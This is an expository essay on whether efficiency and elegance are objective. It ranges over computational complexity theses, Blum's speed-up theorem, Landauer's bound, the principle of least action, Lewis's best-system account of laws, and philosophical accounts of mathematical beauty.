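Ladha and colleagues credit a 1965 paper by F. C. Hennie with the proof that the one-tape machine's running time must grow at least as n², whatever method it uses. The proof uses strings whose middle third is all zeros. To compare the left third with the right third, the machine has to carry about n/3 bits of information across the middle. It can carry them only in its internal state, which holds a fixed number of bits, so it must cross each of the n/3 middle cells a number of times proportional to n. This takes a total number of steps proportional to n². According to *Constructive Separations and Their Consequences* (2022), Wolfgang Maass showed that the bound holds even for a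 one-tape machine that may guess and that succeeds if any of its guesses works.

Changing the machine alters the length of a shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, but it can alter the time needed to recognise palindromes by a factor that grows without limit as the strings get longer. The two-tape machine is about 170 times faster than the one-tape machine on a string of 1,000 symbols and about 170,000 times faster on a string of a million.

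The machine can also reverse the ranking of two algorithms. To find a word in an alphabetical list of a million, the best method on a computer that can jump to any entry is to look in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the word, and repeat. This takes about 20 look-ups. On a tape, the same method moves the head half a million cells to reach the middle, then a quarter of a million to the next entry, and so on, for a total of nearly a million. Reading from the start moves it half a million cells on average, so an agent whose memory was a tape would be right to prefer that method.

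### The invariance and Cobham–Edmonds theses

These gaps are large, but they are not of the worst kind. One machine can simulate another by imitating its steps one at a time, and for many pairs of machines the simulation takes a number of steps that is only a fixed power of the original number. Ladha and colleagues give these examples for a computation of T steps:

| Original machine | Simulated on | Steps in the simulation, up to a constant factor |
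|---|---|---|
| Turing machine with many tapes | Turing machine with two tapes | T log T |
| Turing machine with many tapes | Turing machine with one tape | T² |
| Random-access machine, a simplified ordinary computer | Turing machine with many tapes | T³ |

Peter van Emde Boas generalised from results of this kind to the invariance thesis, which holds that all "reasonable" machines can simulate one another with at most a polynomial increase in time and a constant-factor increase in memory. A polynomial increase means that the simulation's time is bounded by some fixed power of the original time. *The Weak Call-By-Value λ-Calculus is Reasonable for Both Time and Space* (2019) proves that the thesis also holds for a version of the lambda calculus, which has no tape and computes by substituting expressions into one another.

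If the thesis is correct, exact running times vary between reasonable machines, but the same problems can be solved in polynomial time on all of them. Computer scientists call this class of problems P. The Cobham–Edmonds thesis, named after Cobham and Jack Edmonds, is the further claim that the problems in P are exactly those that a machine can feasibly solve.

Suppose one algorithm takes n³ steps and another takes 2ⁿ, on a machine that does a billion steps a second. For an input of size 100, the n³ algorithm takes a thousandth of a second and the 2ⁿ algorithm takes about 40 trillion years. If a less efficient machine has to simulate the n³ algorithm with a cubic increase in time, it could take 10¹⁸ steps, or about 32 years at the same speed. Minds with these two machines would agree that the n³ algorithm is polynomial and the other is not, but the n³ algorithm would be practical for an input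 of this size only on the first machine.

P also has an advantage over narrower classes such as the problems solvable in n² steps. People generally expect a feasible procedure that calls another feasible procedure at each step to be feasible overall. P meets this expectation because the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, whereas an n² procedure that calls another n² procedure at every step takes about n⁴ steps.

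But the boundary of P matches practical feasibility only roughly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an algorithm taking n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would count as feasible and one taking 2^(0.000001n) steps would not, although the second is much faster on any input people are likely to have. Linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of numerical limits, gives a real example. The simplex method can take exponential time in the worst case but is usually fast in practice. The ellipsoid method was the first guaranteed to run in polynomial time, but it was too slow to be useful. Which is more efficient depends on whether one cares about the worst case or the usual one, and complexity theory does not settle that choice. Specialists in property testing, a field that studies huge inputs, regard even reading the whole input as infeasible.

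The word "reasonable" is a more serious problem. Ladha and colleagues observe that researchers often leave it vague, and in practice call a machine reasonable if a Turing machine can simulate it with a polynomial increase in time. Reasonable machines then agree on running time, to within a polynomial, by definition, just as "all true mathematicians" agree about beauty if anyone who disagrees is not counted as one. An independent definition might require a machine's steps to correspond to the time a physical device would take. This would rule out machines that add numbers of any length in one step, because real computers take longer to add longer numbers, and it would make the thesis a claim about physics.

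*A Formalization and Proof of the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (2012) claims to prove the polynomial bound on time without appealing to physics, but only for algorithms that are sequential, deterministic and non-interactive. It does not cover quantum algorithms, which provide the strongest case against the thesis.

### Quantum computers

In the 1990s Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor whole numbers in polynomial time. No one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for this on an ordinary computer. In general, the best known methods for simulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one take exponential time. Quantum computers cannot solve any problem that a Turing machine cannot, but they seem to make some infeasible problems feasible.

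This would refute the invariance thesis if large quantum computers are physically possible and if factoring, or some other problem they solve quickly, is hard for ordinary computers. No one has proved that any such problem is hard for ordinary computers, and quantum computers that are physically impossible would not count as reasonable machines. Ladha and colleagues report that the computer scientist Leonid Levin uses the thesis to argue that no one can build large quantum computers, while the mathematician Gil Kalai argues that they are impossible and that the thesis is therefore true.

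*The Philosophy of Quantum Computing* (2021) takes the thesis to be false but keeps a weaker form of it. Quantum computer designs can all simulate one another efficiently, as ordinary machines can. Each family therefore has its own class of feasible problems, which is the same for every machine in the family.

The case for objectivity is stronger here than it is for shortest descriptions. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one universal machine for measuring program length, but the laws of physics may determine which family of machines anyone can build. If so, whether factoring is feasible has an objective answer that is the same for every agent in the universe, although an agent that knew only about ordinary computers could get it wrong.

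### Problems with no best algorithm

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no best algorithm, even up to a constant factor. For these problems, we can't define the computation required as the amount the best algorithm uses, as we have so far.

Blum's speed-up theorem allows any computable amount of improvement. For example, there is a solvable problem where, for any program that solves it in T(n) steps on input n, another solves it in at most log₂ T(n) steps on all but finitely many inputs. If the first program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps on some input, the second takes at most a million, unless that input is one of the exceptions. A third program improves on the second in the same way, and so on without end.

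Blum's proof constructs such a problem from an infinite list of all programs. For each input, the construction finds the earliest program on the list that answers too quickly and has not yet been proved wrong, and it makes the correct answer differ from that program's answer. The time limits are set so that programs near the start of the list must be extremely slow to avoid being proved wrong, while later programs may be much faster. The obvious way to solve the problem is to rerun the programs on the list, and the early ones take up most of the time. But the construction proves each program wrong at most once, so after some input the first hundred programs never affect the answer again. A faster program can store what happened up to that input and leave those hundred out. Because the list is infinite, a still faster program can always leave out more.

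Every task has a shortest program, even when no one can recognise it. But running times have to be compared across infinitely many inputs, and a task may have no fastest program.

The theorem does not affect ordinary examples such as sorting. Sorting by comparison requires a proved minimum number of comparisons, and methods such as merge sort come within a constant factor of it. Blum designed his problems to have no best solution, but they still refute the claim that every problem has one most efficient procedure on which capable minds must converge. Two civilisations could improve their programs for one of these problems forever and never arrive at the same program, even though they would agree that each change was an improvement.

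### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Physics may also provide a measure of efficiency that does not depend on what counts as a step. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whatever it held before. The bit has two possible states before the erasure and one afterwards, so its entropy, which measures the number of possible states on a logarithmic scale, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses. At temperature T this means releasing heat of at least

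E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. The minimum doesn't depend on the material, so it is the same for a silicon chip and for any computer another civilisation might build, provided both work at this temperature. At 3 kelvin it is a hundred times lower.

The figure assumes that the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026), which calculates the minimum energy needed to fit a straight line to data, states further assumptions: the device is in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings, its average energy is the same before and after, and each of its logical states has the same internal entropy. The bound also describes an ideal process that wastes no energy, and real devices usually use more. For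 example, a device has a mismatch cost when its inputs are distributed differently from those for which it wastes least, so its energy efficiency depends partly on where it is used.

In *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues review experiments that try to reach Landauer's bound with classical and quantum devices. They also review theoretical work on erasure that must finish in a limited time or in surroundings too small to absorb heat without changing. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) lists other things besides erasure that dissipate energy, including generating random numbers and building a system out of separate modules.

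Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any Turing machine has a reversible counterpart, which computes the same function but never discards anything it would need in order to run backwards. The reversible machine records every step, copies the answer onto a blank part of the tape, and then runs the computation in reverse, which clears the record without erasing it in Landauer's sense. Landauer had thought that most real computation has to discard information at almost every step, so its minimum energy would grow with the number of steps. Bennett's result means that Landauer's bound sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but not for a computation that can avoid erasing.

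Bennett's method needs more memory instead. A computation that takes a million steps may need only 20 cells of memory, but a record of all its steps needs about a million. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) describes this as an exponential increase in memory for some computations, and cites later papers that found better compromises between memory and time. Real reversible devices also waste less energy when they run slowly. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026) finds that, for any fixed schedule of operations, energy use falls as the available time increases, so the schedule that uses the least energy takes all the available time.

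### Choosing between time, memory, energy and accuracy

An algorithm can also trade accuracy for speed. Suppose a city wants to place as few guards as possible at crossroads so that every street has a guard at one or both ends. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm that always finds the smallest number, but a quick method never uses more than twice that number. The city picks any street with no guard at either end, puts a guard at each end, and repeats this until every street has a guard. The chosen streets share no crossroads, so even the best arrangement needs at least one guard for each of them, and the quick method uses two.

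When several resources matter, one procedure is plainly worse than another if it uses at least as much of every resource and more of some. Economists say that the better procedure dominates the worse one. Four imaginary programs for the same task show what remains after ruling out the dominated ones:

| Program | Time | Memory | Cost if 1 GB is worth 1 second | Cost if 1 GB is worth 5 seconds | Cost if 1 GB is worth 50 seconds |
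|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 seconds | 8 GB | **18** | 50 | 410 |
| B | 20 seconds | 2 GB | 22 | **30** | 120 |
| C | 60 seconds | 0.5 GB | 60.5 | 62.5 | **85** |
| D | 30 seconds | 4 GB | 34 | 50 | 230 |

Program B dominates D because it is faster and uses less memory. No one who wants to save time or memory has a reason to choose D over B, and this follows from the measurements alone. None of A, B and C dominates another. Program A is best for someone with plenty of memory and little time, and C is best for someone with plenty of time and little memory. Once the task, the machine and the list of resources are fixed, the set of undominated programs is objective. The choice within that set depends on how much the agent values each resource, so two agents could agree on every measurement in the table and correctly choose different programs.

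## Whether the laws of nature optimise anything

When each of two programs beats the other in some respect, which is better depends on what someone wants from them. But no one chooses how light or a falling stone moves, and physicists can derive both motions by assuming that some quantity is minimised. If nature does follow an optimisation principle, at least one ranking of alternatives doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. However, the minimisation may only be a feature of how physicists write their equations.

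### From least time to least action

In 1662 the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat showed that light travels between two points along the path that takes the least time. Suppose it passes from air, where its speed is v₁, into water, where its speed is v₂. Let α and β be the angles its path makes with the vertical in air and in water. Moving the crossing point a small distance d along the surface adds d sin α / v₁ to the time in air and takes d sin β / v₂ off the time in water. At the quickest crossing point these changes cancel, which gives Snell's law of refraction:

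sin α / sin β = v₁ / v₂

*The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics* (Glick, 2023) recounts that Gottfried Leibniz found this more satisfying than René Descartes's derivation, which compared light to colliding balls. But in 1678 Christiaan Huygens obtained the same path from waves. In his theory, every point that light reaches becomes the source of a new spherical wave, and the sum of these waves determines where the light goes next, without any comparison between routes.

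Leibniz thought the whole world was the product of a similar economy. In section 6 of his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), which *Principles of Metaphysical Certainty* (2025) quotes, he claims that God chose the world that is "the simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena". These two aims can conflict, so the choice depends on how much weight each aim gets, which Leibniz could leave for God to decide.

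In the 1740s Pierre Maupertuis claimed that every natural process keeps a quantity called action as small as possible. He defined the action of a moving particle as its mass times its speed times the distance it covers, added up along its path. He called action nature's expense and took the principle as evidence of a wise Creator. Veldman (2023) argues in *Mathematizing Metaphysics* that the claim failed because no mathematical version of it could meet all three of its requirements: action had to behave like a resource, nature had always to minimise it, and the law had to cover every process.

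Action makes a poor resource because it has no natural zero and its sign is a convention, whereas spending money differs from receiving it. Leonhard Euler, who supported Maupertuis, noticed this. Maupertuis also had to write separate versions of the principle for levers and for collisions, each minimising a different quantity. A balanced lever does not move, so its action is zero and cannot be used to find where the pivot should be.

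Light reflected from a curved mirror does not always take the path of least action, as Jean d'Alembert and Patrick d'Arcy pointed out in the 1750s. Suppose a round room has a mirrored wall 5 metres from the centre, with a lamp 3 metres to the left of the centre and a camera 3 metres to the right. Light from the lamp can reach the camera by reflecting off a point on the wall equidistant from both, a route of 2 × √(5² + 3²) ≈ 11.7 metres. Moving the point of reflection an eighth of the way round the wall in either direction would shorten the route to about 11.0 metres, but light does not reach the camera that way. Light travels through air at a constant speed, so the longer route takes more time as well as more action. Fermat's principle of least time therefore needs correcting too, although Glick treats it as a clear case of optimisation.

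Veldman thinks Maupertuis could have answered any one of these objections, for instance by saying that nature only tends towards a minimum, but not all of them together. Scientists kept the principle but dropped the theology. Profumo (2026) argues in *What Naturalness Measures* that the expectation that nature is simple has outlasted every justification given for it, from God's economy to Paul Dirac's trust in beautiful equations. He adds that this history does not show that the expectation is wrong.

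### Newton's law from stationary action

Modern physicists use a different definition of action, which comes from William Rowan Hamilton. For one particle moving along a line, it is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over time:

S = ∫ (½mẋ² − V(x)) dt

Here x is the particle's position, ẋ its velocity, m its mass and V(x) its potential energy. The particle's starting and ending positions and times are fixed.

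Suppose a one-kilogram ball leaves someone's hand and returns to it two seconds later. If gravity accelerates it at 10 metres per second squared, it rises 5 metres. We can compare this with staying in the hand and with an imaginary path of the same shape that is twice as high. The figures are in joule-seconds:

| Path | Kinetic energy over time | Potential energy over time | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
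| Stays in the hand | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rises 5 metres | 33.3 | 66.7 | **−33.3** |
| Rises 10 metres | 133.3 | 133.3 | 0 |

The real path has the least action of the three. Measuring height from a point 10 metres lower would reduce every action by 200 without changing their order, so Hamilton's action has no natural zero either.

To find the real path among all the possible ones, change x(t) slightly to x(t) + εη(t), where ε is a small number and η is any smooth function that is zero at both ends. To first order in ε, the action changes by

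δS = ε ∫ (mẋη̇ − V′(x)η) dt

Integrating the first term by parts moves the time derivative from η to ẋ. The boundary terms vanish because η is zero at both ends, leaving

δS = −ε ∫ (mẍ + V′(x)) η dt

The action is stationary if this is zero for every choice of η. If the bracket were positive around some moment, we could choose an η that was positive around that moment and zero elsewhere, and δS would not be zero. The same goes for a negative bracket. So the bracket must be zero at every moment:

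mẍ = −V′(x)

The right-hand side is the force on the particle and ẍ is its acceleration, so this is Newton's law, F = ma. Every step also works in reverse, so any path that obeys Newton's law has stationary action.

### Stationary without being least

The derivation required only that small changes to the path make no first-order difference to the action. This is true at a minimum, but also at a maximum or a saddle point, where some changes raise the action and others lower it.

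A weight on a spring shows the difference. This system is a harmonic oscillator, with potential energy ½kx² and a period of 2π/ω, where ω = √(k/m). Moriconi (2021), in *Condition for minimal Harmonic Oscillator Action*, considers a true path that lasts for a time τ and adds a deviation η to it. The action of the altered path is exactly the action of the true path plus S[η], the action of the deviation by itself. For a deviation in the shape of a single arch, η = κ sin(πt/τ), this extra action is

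S[η] = (mκ²τ/4)(π²/τ² − ω²)

It is positive only if τ is less than π/ω, half a period. Moriconi also proves that, below this limit, every other deviation raises the action, so the true path is a minimum.

For example, if a one-kilogram weight has a period of two seconds and the arch is 10 centimetres high, the deviation raises the action by about 0.037 joule-seconds over half a second but lowers it by about 0.021 over one and a half seconds. Over the longer time, the weight still follows Newton's law, although the altered path has less action. A deviation with one arch up and one arch down, η = κ sin(2πt/τ), raises the action by about 0.029 over the same one and a half seconds, so the true path is a saddle point.

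Moriconi compares this with routes on a globe. The shortest route from the North Pole to a nearby place runs along a great circle. If you continue along that circle past the South Pole, you are still going straight ahead, but the other way round is now shorter. Infinitely many equally short routes meet at the South Pole, just as infinitely many swings of different sizes bring the weight back to the middle after half a period. *When action is not least for systems with action-dependent Lagrangians* (2022) explains that, in systems that conserve energy, the action is a minimum until neighbouring true paths first meet again, and a saddle point afterwards.

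Over short intervals, the weight's path still has the least action, and those who think nature is economical could cite this in reply. But the weight moves in the same way whether a physicist studies half a second of its motion or a minute. Whether its path has the least action depends only on the interval chosen, while the action is stationary over every interval. So stationary action is a better candidate than least action for an objective feature of the motion.

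### A principle of nature or a way of writing equations

Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who put the principle of least action at the centre of mechanics in 1788, considered it "a simple and general result of the laws of mechanics". Ernst Mach thought such principles reflect the economy of human thought. In *Between Laws and Models*, the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield objects to reading the principle's fixed end point as a purpose. The principle is equivalent to differential equations in which earlier states lead to later ones, and he thinks these equations support an ordinary causal reading at least as well as the principle supports a purposive one.

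It is also easy to turn any law into a minimum principle. Newton's law is mẍ − F = 0, so among all paths with a given starting position and velocity, the true path minimises ∫(mẍ − F)² dt, with a value of zero. The same method works however complicated the law is, so the existence of a minimum principle is not by itself evidence that nature economises.

Max Planck believed that the principle of least action came closer than any other law to the ideal goal of theoretical research. He was impressed that it survived relativity, which overturned so many theorems, and that the action is the same for observers in different states of motion, which makes the action objective in the sense of invariance. Glick builds on this by treating the principle as a constraint, like the conservation of energy. He argues that it would probably still have held if the forces in nature had been different, so it is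 more than an accidental consequence of the actual laws of motion. The principle and Newton's law can each be derived from the other, so deriving the principle from Newton's law does not make Newton's law more basic.

This resilience arises partly because physicists choose an expression for the action to fit each theory. The form above also leaves out friction. Even so, one simple recipe covers a wide range of motions, and Glick is right that this needs explaining, but he does not explain it by optimisation. He points out that the calculation takes both end points as given, so a beam of light is not trying to reach a target, and that nothing makes a stationary value "best".

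Richard Feynman's path-integral version of quantum theory explains stationary action without any comparison of routes. Every possible path contributes an arrow of the same length, whose direction depends on the path's action S divided by ħ, the reduced Planck constant (about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). Adding the arrows tip to tail and squaring the length of the result gives the probability of reaching the end point. Near the path of stationary action, neighbouring paths have almost the same action, so their arrows point nearly the same way and add up. Elsewhere the arrows point in all directions and cancel.

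For the one-kilogram ball, a path that peaks one millimetre too high has about a millionth of a joule-second more action than Newton's path, which turns its arrow around 2 × 10²⁷ times. The paths whose arrows don't cancel are too close to Newton's for anyone to tell them apart. This account requires the action to be stationary, not that it be a minimum, so it also works for the weight on a spring.

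The philosopher Michael Stöltzner concluded in 1994 that path integrals rule out a particle that behaves as if it had a goal, and Yemima Ben-Menahem argued in 2018 that they completely defeat the teleological reading. Glick replies that the arrows belong to paths through an abstract space of configurations, so they do not interfere as ripples on a pond do, and that Feynman himself seems to have treated the paths as a way to make predictions. He concludes that the theory supplies no causal mechanism to replace purpose. This is a fair objection to calling the account causal, but it does not restore Maupertuis's claim that nature is thrifty. Every path gets an arrow of the same length, whatever its action, so the rule does not favour small actions.

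The principle may still reveal something about possibility, because it compares the path a system takes with paths it doesn't take. Joel Katzav argued in 2004 that this conflicts with dispositional essentialism, the view that the world consists of objects with built-in dispositions, such as an electron's disposition to repel other electrons. According to *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (Terekhovich, 2015), Katzav thought the comparison implies that a system's action could have had other values and its equations of motion could have been different. The dispositions would then depend on something like a law. Brian Ellis answered that obeying the principle is part of the essence of being a physical object. Karim Thébault and Benjamin Smart answered that the other paths need only be logically possible, even if the object could not really have followed them.

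Terekhovich goes further and gives the unobserved paths a kind of reality. In his account, a system moves along all possible paths at once in a "possible realm", and these combine to produce the one history that anyone observes. This takes Feynman's sum literally, but no experiment could distinguish it from the view that the extra paths are only a method of calculation. Even Terekhovich rejects what he calls the "mystic economy of nature".

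### Laws as the best summary

David Lewis's best-system account of laws is a modern version, without God, of Leibniz's balance between simple hypotheses and rich phenomena. On this account, the optimisation is among descriptions of the world. *Accept No Substitutes* (Sider 2025) describes it as a competition between systems, each a set of true sentences together with everything they imply. A system is simple if it follows from short axioms, and strong if it rules out many possible worlds. "Everything is identical to itself" is simple but rules out nothing, while a list of what happens at every point is strong but very long. The laws of nature, on this account, are the theorems of the system that best balances simplicity and strength. No one has to compare the systems, because they are abstract and have these qualities whether or not anyone considers them.

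On this view, little remains to dispute about whether least action or Newton's law is fundamental. Each implies the other for the physical systems that both cover, so a deductive system that contains one contains both. Terekhovich objects that this doesn't explain why such a basic law refers to paths that nothing takes. Lewis's followers can answer that the other paths appear as part of a convenient axiom, and that only actual events make it true.

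The balance between strength and brevity is harder to make objective. Suppose a world consists of 1,000 lamps in a row, each red or green. The first 990 alternate, starting with red, and the last ten show no pattern. One system states only the alternation, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements. Another also lists the colours of the last ten, which leaves one arrangement but needs longer axioms. Neither system is both stronger and shorter than the other. It is a law that lamp 997 is green if the standard values strength enough to favour the second system, and an accident if it favours the first.

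Lewis worried that the standards might simply be ours. If "law" meant whatever best meets the standards of actual physicists, there would have been no laws without physicists. Holding today's standards fixed, even for worlds without physicists, does not help much. As Sider explains, another community could use different standards and truthfully call different things laws, much as groups with different tastes in music call different songs cool.

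Lewis replied that if nature is kind, one system will be best by every reasonable standard. The lamp world would be kind if all 1,000 lamps alternated. A single short sentence would then leave only one possible arrangement, and no one who cared at all about both simplicity and strength would prefer the long list. Sider thinks objectivity requires this kind of agreement, in which sentences about laws have the same truth value whichever admissible standard we use.

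The reply works only if the world is kind. Physicists have described many phenomena with a few equations, which is some evidence that it is, but they were looking for short equations and judged them by their own standards. "Reasonable" standards must also exclude those rigged to rank the long list highest. Sider excludes these as less natural than the others, and Lewis requires the competing systems to use only terms for natural properties, so the earlier uncertainty about which properties are natural applies here too. Sider also admits that the boundary between admissible and inadmissible standards may not be objective.

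Lewis's definition does not guarantee that the world is simple. If coin tosses had set the colours of all 1,000 lamps, the best system would almost certainly be either nearly empty or little better than a list of the colours. The best system can be both short and strong only if the world is regular enough to describe briefly, and neither physicists nor their definition of "law" could create that regularity.

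## What mathematicians mean by elegance

Mathematicians rarely count a proof's symbols before calling it elegant, whereas Lewis judged systems partly by the length of their axioms. Philosophers disagree about which quality mathematicians are praising. Most writers on the subject discuss beauty, and treat elegance as either the same quality or one part of it.

### Four test cases

Mathematicians admire some results and merely accept others, and an account of elegance has to explain the difference. They admire Euclid's proof that the primes never run out. They also admire Euler's identity,

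e^(iπ) + 1 = 0

which came first when Wells (1990), in *Are These the Most Beautiful?*, asked readers of a mathematics magazine to score 24 theorems for beauty. Here e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms, and i is a square root of −1. The identity is a special case of Euler's formula, e^(iθ) = cos θ + i sin θ. Setting θ to π, which is half a turn, gives −1 + 0. If complex numbers are points on a plane, multiplying by e^(iθ) rotates the plane through the angle θ, so the identity amounts to the fact that half a turn takes 1 to −1.

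The four-colour theorem has had a cooler reception. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet so that countries sharing a border differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They assumed that some map needs a fifth colour and took one with as few countries as possible. They showed that every such map contains at least one arrangement of countries from a list of well over a thousand. For each arrangement, a computer checked that a four-colouring of some smaller map would lead to a four-colouring of the whole. The smaller map must have a four-colouring, because the original was the smallest map without one. The original therefore has one too, which contradicts the assumption. Other mathematicians cut the list to 633 in 1997 but still needed a computer. Enayat (2026) observes in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that no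 individual could realistically read through the machine's checks, though anyone can rerun them.

John Milnor's exotic spheres, from 1956, are the most disputed case. A seven-dimensional sphere consists of all the points at distance 1 from a centre in eight-dimensional space. Milnor constructed other shapes whose points can be matched with the sphere's continuously in both directions, but never smoothly in both directions. In *The Phenomenology of Mathematical Beauty* (1997), Rota recalled that this astonished everyone but that no one thought of calling it beautiful. That probably doesn't reflect current opinion, since the citation for Milnor's 2011 Abel Prize mentions the exotic spheres and describes all his work as supremely beautiful.

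### Hardy's criteria and Erdős's Book

Hardy separated a theorem's seriousness from its purely aesthetic qualities. He held that a serious theorem connects significant ideas, which are general and deep. A general idea helps to prove theorems of many different kinds. The fact that 8712 and 9801 are multiples of their reversals (4 × 2178 and 9 × 1089) lacks this generality. Hardy pictured ideas in layers, with deeper ideas lower down, and placed irrational numbers below whole numbers. He therefore thought the theorem that √2 is irrational was deeper than Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes.

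Hardy found the purely aesthetic qualities of unexpectedness, inevitability and economy in both theorems. In Euclid's proof, multiplying the primes and adding 1 is unexpected, the conclusion then follows inevitably, and the only tool is division. A chess problem also needs an unexpected move and a purpose for every piece. But its solution branches into many variations, and Hardy thought that real mathematicians tend to despise proofs that list cases which do not differ deeply. The four-colour proof fails his test because it also lists many such cases.

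Rota used Milnor's discovery of exotic spheres to argue that surprise does not make a theorem beautiful. The example is compatible with Hardy's account, because Hardy also required inevitability and economy, and Milnor's proof needed advanced tools from several fields. Euler's identity is harder to reconcile with Hardy's account. It astonishes people who learned about e, i and π separately, but not someone who already thinks of e^(iθ) as a rotation. Unexpectedness therefore depends on the reader's expectations as well as on the theorem.

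The best argument for realism is that Hardy's other criteria do not depend on readers in this way. Whether an idea from one proof also works in twenty others is a fact about the proofs. *Reflecting on beauty* (Jevtić, Kostić and Maksimović, 2024) uses facts of this kind to define beauty. On its definition, a piece of mathematics is more beautiful the more of the mathematical world it reflects. The paper ranks the cube above the cone because the cube belongs to more families of objects and shares its symmetries with the octahedron. It also ranks Euclid's proof above a well-known proof of Pythagoras's theorem that rearranges triangles, because Euclid's proof uses contradiction, which is more widespread in mathematics than the geometrical ideas in the other proof.

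They borrow a comparison from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A trainer who calls a racehorse beautiful is expressing an opinion about an objective fact, that this is the kind of horse that wins races. The comparison shows that an aesthetic judgement can respond to something objective, but it doesn't show that mathematicians are responding to how many connections something has. The number 0 turns up in more branches of mathematics than the cube does, and few people would call it more beautiful.

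Erdős's Book of the best proofs adds the idea of a ranking. Erdős, who was not a believer, joked that God keeps it, and told an audience in 1985 that a mathematician need not believe in God but should believe in the Book. If there is such a book, the best proof of a theorem is best before anyone finds it. But when Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler compiled *Proofs from THE BOOK* in his honour, they opened it with six proofs that there are infinitely many primes. One descends from Euler, who showed that the sum

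1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + …

eventually passes any limit, which it could not do if the list of primes ended. The same sum for the square numbers, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never reaches 2, so Euler's argument also shows that primes are in a sense more crowded than squares. It proves more than Euclid's argument but also uses more. As with programs that trade time for memory, neither dominates the other. A realist can accept this by giving up the single best proof and keeping a partial ranking, in which some proofs are plainly worse than others.

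A mind with unlimited memory would still find most of the qualities Hardy admired. It could hold all 633 arrangements in memory at once, but they would still differ little from one another, and Euclid's proof would be just as economical. It would never forget a proof, so no proof could surprise it twice, but people who know Euclid's proof by heart still enjoy it.

### Beauty as enlightenment or explanation

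Rota answered his own question with "enlightenment", by which he meant seeing how things fit together. He thought mathematicians prefer the word "beauty" because enlightenment comes in degrees and they are uncomfortable with anything so vague. *A Definition of Mathematical Beauty and Its History* (Blåsjö, 2012) quotes Rota's observation that people remember a beautiful theorem as a sudden flash of insight and forget the slow work it took to understand it.

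Mathematicians' habit of re-proving theorems supports this view. Enayat recounts a thought experiment from 1999 in which Yehuda Rav imagined a machine that instantly answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. Rav thought mathematicians would still want proofs, because they value the methods and connections in a proof as well as the truth of the result. Similarly, the four-colour proof is unpopular because it establishes that four colours are enough but leaves most readers with little idea why.

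Rota held that a theorem's beauty is as objective as its truth, and that mathematicians observe and agree on both. Philosophers often count him as a reductionist, someone who thinks that beauty is really something else, but the label fits badly. In a foreword to Rota's *Indiscrete Thoughts* (1997), the philosopher Robert Sokolowski describes Rota's arguments about how some things are founded on others as strongly antireductionist. Rota also distinguished beauty from elegance, which he thought was mainly a matter of presentation. In his usage, rewriting a proof neatly could make it more elegant without making its theorem more beautiful.

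The exotic spheres are a bigger problem for Rota's view than for Hardy's. They taught mathematicians that two shapes can be the same continuously but not smoothly, which is highly enlightening. If no one found this beautiful, as Rota claimed, then beauty must depend on something besides enlightenment. Euler's identity raises the opposite problem, because people praise it even though Euler's formula covers every angle and so enlightens more. Perhaps they admire the identity as an emblem of the formula, but admiring an emblem is itself an aesthetic response.

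Cain Todd (2008) was more sceptical, suggesting that scientists' aesthetic praise may really be praise for a theory's success as knowledge. Dutilh Novaes reduces Hardy's criteria to explanation, and understands a proof as a dialogue between someone who tries to convince and someone who looks for gaps. Marc Lange is more specific about explanation. He argues that if a theorem has a striking feature, such as symmetry, a proof explains the theorem only if it uses that feature, and that this also makes the proof beautiful. Blåsjö (2018) criticises Lange's account in *Mathematicians Versus Philosophers in Recent Work on Mathematical Beauty*.

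An elegant way to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is to write them in a row and again in reverse underneath. Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so twice the sum is 10,100 and the sum is 5,050. The argument uses the symmetry of the list to show why the sum is half of 100 × 101. Adding the numbers one at a time gives the same answer but doesn't show why, and mathematicians wouldn't call it elegant.

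Jevtić and colleagues object that reductionists must think mathematicians can't tell their aesthetic judgements from their judgements about knowledge. This objection is not decisive, since people often misdescribe their reasons. A better objection is that readers sometimes praise a proof for a feature that makes it less explanatory. A trick may delight a reader because nothing prepared for it, but the same lack of preparation makes the proof explain less. Todd later moved to a middle position. According to Breitenbach and Rizza, he now holds that these judgements express feelings that indicate how well one's thinking is going, and that the feelings are aesthetic when that thinking seems to fit its object.

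A mind with unlimited memory would still need explanations. It could store every case of the four-colour proof and still wonder why the number is four rather than five. But if explaining means satisfying a particular listener, as Dutilh Novaes's account of proof as dialogue suggests, then elegance depends partly on the listener, and one who never lost track of an argument would not need a proof to be short.

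### Beauty in the reader's thinking

Angela Breitenbach builds on Kant's view that people feel beauty when imagination and understanding work together freely. She finds this freedom in the search for a proof, since the strict rules a proof follows seem to leave no room for it. The idea of multiplying all the primes on a list and adding 1, for example, does not follow from the definition of a prime. Someone had to imagine that number before seeing what it would prove, and a reader who understands the proof repeats the discovery. On her account, the pleasure comes from awareness that one's intellectual powers fit together.

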